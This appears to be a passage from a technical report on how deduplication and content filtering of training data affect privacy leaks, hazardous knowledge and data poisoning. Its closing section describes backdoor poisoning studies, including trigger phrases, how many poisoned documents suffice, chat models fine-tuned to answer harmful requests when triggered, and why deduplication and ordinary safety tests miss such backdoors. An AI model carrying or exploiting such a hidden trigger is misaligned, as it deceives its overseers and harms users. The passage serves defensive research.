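Near-duplicate removal allowed a stronger attack even when the program kept one copy from each cluster. The researchers planted eight pictures that each resembled the target but not one another. If the target was present, its resemblance to all eight linked them into one cluster, and the program kept only one picture. If the target was absent, the program kept all eight. This attack identified 90% of the targets at the same false positive rate.

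Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a version of the attack for text, which could reveal a diagnosis on a medical form if the attacker knows the rest of the form. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker plants passages that overlap with the form and have a distinctive phrase at each end. If the diagnosis is right, deduplication removes the repeated text and leaves the two phrases next to each other. The attacker then checks which pair of phrases the model assigns the highest probability. The attacker must plant the passages before the developer collects the data, and must know roughly how the deduplication works.

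The same dependence can invalidate a differential privacy guarantee. The researchers planted 256 near-duplicates of one picture, removed duplicates, and trained with DP-SGD. Including or leaving out the original determined whether up to 256 other records stayed in the training set, but the guarantee assumed that only one record would change. They showed that when the stated ε was 1, 1.5 and 3, the true ε was at least 7.5, 17 and 22, respectively. A developer can avoid this by defining the guarantee per person instead of per record and removing duplicates only within each person's records. Copies held by different people remain, so the developer has to account for them separately.

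Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication because repeated data is the greater risk. Duplicates make leaks more likely for every user, while an attack like theirs takes deliberate effort.

Other parts of a system can also reveal training data. In one experiment, researchers simulated a filter that stops a model from outputting any text in its training set. They added 1,000 secret keys to the filter's index without training the model on them. By checking which guesses the filter blocked, they recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries per key. Developers who remove secrets from training data should therefore also remove them from any filter index. They should also check the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because it can store frequently repeated strings, such as the usernames of individual Reddit users in GPT-2's tokenizer.

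### What European authorities expect

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so developers may want to claim that a model contains no personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case.

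The developer has to show that there is only an insignificant risk of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model. The developer has to show the same for the risk that the model reveals such data in response to queries, whether or not the user intended it. The assessment has to consider every means of obtaining the data that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

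The Board expects authorities to examine how the developer selected and filtered the data and trained the model, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference and extraction. Deduplication can count as data preparation, but a record of deleted copies does not show that the remaining risk is insignificant. A low average extraction rate is also weak evidence of this if a few people's details remain easy to recover.

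### What to do first

Developers should start by removing or masking personal data they do not need, in every version of a document and in both inputs and expected answers. They should delete passwords and other working secrets rather than mask them, and the owners should change those secrets if possible. An attacker may be able to work out a masked name from the surrounding text, so if the details there identify the person, the developer should remove them too or leave out the record.

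Deduplication comes after masking, since running it first would leave one copy of each secret. Masking can make different people's records look identical, so before deleting anything, the deduplication program should compare the unmasked records or use a separate code for each person. Developers should also count how many documents mention each remaining identifier, because text matching will miss reworded copies.

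Developers should leave out records that would cause serious harm if leaked, or train on them with differential privacy. With differential privacy, they should decide what unit to protect, such as a document or a person, before setting the privacy parameter ε, and limit the number of records per unit. If differential privacy makes the model too inaccurate to be useful, a system that looks up records only for authorised users may be safer than training on them.

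The final step is to test the finished model with prompts that reflect what different attackers might know: a name alone, a few facts about the person, or the full record with one detail missing. Each type of data needs its own test, with many attempts per person and a comparison group of similar people who were not in the training set. Tests that use canaries (planted secrets) also need care, because Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a canary with a fixed number of copies became easier to detect when the training data also contained other secrets repeated more often. They recommend testing with the secret visible in the prompt, hidden, and replaced by another value, to distinguish copying from the prompt from memory.

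## Dangerous content

Removing copies of a hazardous text from the training data makes a model less likely to recite it, but may not make the model less able to explain the content in its own words. Extraction tests don't measure that ability, so testers have to ask the model questions that require the knowledge.

No published study appears to have compared the hazardous knowledge of otherwise identical models trained with and without deduplication. The indirect evidence suggests that deduplication does not reliably reduce such knowledge. One copy of each document stays in the training set, and other sources usually explain the same things in different words.

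O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came closest to a test in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained a model with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of deduplicated web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included extra instructional and specialised material. It scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio, a four-way multiple-choice test that uses fairly harmless biology questions as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they also used a harder version that hides the alternatives from the model. When they trained again without documents on the topic, the score on the harder version fell to chance.

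Deduplication had therefore left enough text for the model to learn the material. But the study did not include a model trained on the data before deduplication, so it does not show whether removing copies had reduced what the model learned. The web text was a version of DCLM, in which Su and colleagues found many remaining near-duplicates, so missed copies may also have contributed.

### How knowledge depends on the number of documents

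Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how models' knowledge of a fact varies with the number of training documents that contain it. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as "Dante" and "Florence". BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

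People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so rare facts are not simply harder. The researchers also deleted every document they had counted for a sample of questions and trained a new model on the rest. Its accuracy was much lower on questions that originally had many documents, which suggests that the knowledge came from those documents.

This is better evidence for content filtering than for deduplication, which would have left one document from each group of copies. The counts also mix copies with independent sources, and in a manual check only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question.

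Still, the curve gives a rough idea of what deduplication might achieve. Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. If copies raise accuracy as much as independent documents do, cutting 10,000 documents to 1,000 would lower it by about 10 points. Repetition has a far larger effect on verbatim copying. When models write freely, they reproduce a sequence that appears ten times in the training data roughly a thousand times as often as one that appears once.

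Models may also learn less from copies than from independent explanations. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, continued training OLMo 2 models on 36 recent computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They kept the amount of text about each document the same, measured in tokens, but varied its form. Some models trained on repeated copies of the original, and others on paraphrases or on new explanations written as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page. The table shows the 7B model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, under conditions close to its original training.

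| Added training text | Questions about stated facts | Questions that require inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and new explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model that never trained on the originals answered the most questions correctly, but it gave exact phrases from the originals a lower probability than the model trained on repeated copies did. A model can therefore be worse at reproducing a document's wording but better at using its content.

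A deduplication program would normally keep all three new explanations, because a textbook chapter and a forum answer about the same method share too little wording to be flagged as duplicates. The benefit of new explanations was small at 1 billion weights and grew with model size. The experiment lasted only 100 training steps and used harmless subjects, so it did not measure this benefit for hazardous knowledge.

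Deleting every document that states a fact may not stop a model from learning it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that models trained only on individual coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased, even though no single document stated this. Working out a complicated technical procedure from scattered hints is much harder, though.

### When removing copies could help

Deduplication should help most when hazardous information comes from a single document that many sites have copied. Removing the copies could cut the number of exposures from hundreds to one, and no independent sources would make up for the loss. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes planting invented facts in the training data of models with 360 million weights. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. On that curve, cutting exposures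 from 300 to one would remove most of what the model had learned, while cutting them from 5,000 to 1,000 would change little.

Larger models may need far fewer exposures. Wei and colleagues found that one copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. Lee, Huang and colleagues found that when they trained with small batches, exact repetition improved results only up to about 20 exposures, after which the model overfitted. Cutting 50 copies to 20 might therefore leave the model with just as much knowledge.

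A developer could measure the effect by planting invented technical facts, some in many copies of one document and others in independent explanations, then questioning models trained with and without deduplication. The questions should take several forms, because a model that has learned a fact may still answer wrongly if it has not learned to respond to that kind of question. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that models trained on facts only as plain statements could produce none of them in a list format. When the researchers wrote 20% of the facts as requests and tested the models on other facts, the models produced 74% of the tested facts in that format.

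### Filtering by content

A content filter removes documents because of their subject, whether or not they are duplicated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes changes to training data as an effective way to limit dual-use knowledge, which has both helpful and harmful uses, but warns that the experiments are expensive and error-prone.

*Deep Ignorance* filtered training data in two stages. A program first searched the data for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on topics related to biological threats. It then sent any document with at least two of the terms to a small classifier, which judged whether the text belonged to the topic. Only about 8% of the web documents reached the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed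 every document the term search flagged.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. Further training of up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens also failed to restore the hazardous knowledge, and this was over ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could still use a hazardous passage if it was in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web for the missing text.

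Anthropic's experiment found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and replaced it with other text, so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where chance is 25%:

reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

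Filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing and did not significantly lower its scores on tests of harmless abilities. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so the result is weak evidence of how much knowledge the filter would remove from a stronger model.

The classifier that scored best on machine-written test documents did badly in practice. When Chen and colleagues added it as a second check, the trained model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than the one trained without any filtering. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the test documents. An auditor should therefore check how a model trained on the filtered data performs, as well as the classifier's accuracy.

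Hazardous passages can also appear inside otherwise harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens from the training data, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

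However, even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter much weaker. Lowering the threshold for removal made up for some of this in larger models, but it also removed more harmless text. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

Some researchers prefer to control hazardous knowledge without removing the text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes confining the knowledge to certain weights during training, so that the developer can disable them afterward. The method tolerates some hazardous text being missed by the labels, but training takes more computation. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) argues that hazardous and useful knowledge share too many concepts to separate cleanly. It instead marks hazardous sentences with a special token and trains the model to give hazardous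 answers only when the token is present. Without the token, accuracy on hazardous questions stayed near 18%, while the models kept 93% of their score on a general knowledge test. But the knowledge remains in the model, so this method may give less protection if attackers can retrain it.

Outsiders can rarely check a company's filter. In the model card for an open-weight model, quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI mentions filtering out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. According to O'Brien and colleagues, no developer that mentions such filters has given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it tested the result.

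### Copies that a content filter misses

A filter can remove the web version of a document but keep a scan or translation of it. Scanning errors affect a term search less than deduplication, because the search has to match only two words. If 99% of a scan's characters are right and the errors are independent, a 12-letter technical term comes through intact 89% of the time. If the document contains two such terms, once each, both survive in about 79% of scans, so the search misses about one scan in five. If it contains five such terms, the search misses fewer than one in 1,000.

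Translations are harder to catch because an English term list misses most documents in other languages. Developers need term lists and classifiers for each language in the training set, and should test them on scans and transcripts as well as clean web text.

Deduplication tools can help find dangerous documents that a content filter missed. Two versions of a document may fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, so the filter removes only one of them. To find the other, a developer can search the remaining data for near-duplicates of everything the filter removed. For a small set of especially hazardous documents, the developer can also use embeddings to search for scans and translations, and have specialists check the matches. The developer should keep the removed text under restricted access during this work.

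### Poisoned documents

An attacker can also plant harmful text in training data, which is known as data poisoning. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents it takes to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. Each poisoned document contained the opening of a harmless text, the trigger, and a few hundred random tokens. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016%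 of the training tokens.

This seems to conflict with the Hubble experiment, in which the same number of copies had less effect in a larger training set. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra data. But Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller model sizes on half and twice the usual amount of data, and the attack worked about equally well.

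The two studies also measured different things. A model needs to learn only one simple association, shared by all the poisoned documents, to acquire the backdoor, but it must learn a long series of specific tokens to recite a passage. Dilution may also be hard to detect at this number of exposures, since 256 copies were enough for near-perfect membership tests even with Hubble's larger training set. Neither study tested both effects in the same models.

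If an attacker posts the same page on 250 websites, removing exact and near-duplicates should leave one copy, far fewer than the 100 documents that failed to create a backdoor in this study. Deduplication would not stop the study's own attack, because the poisoned documents share almost nothing except the trigger. MinHash would find very little overlap between them, and the trigger is too short to be caught by a search for repeated 50-token passages.

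A quality filter would probably remove pages of random tokens, but an attacker can also use fluent text. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on harmful questions that contained a trigger and were paired with helpful answers. The models learned to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

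Developers could look for unusual phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated documents, though names and slogans would cause many false alarms. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one backdoor, but the study did not test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training. Ordinary safety tests are unlikely to find a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until a prompt contains the trigger.
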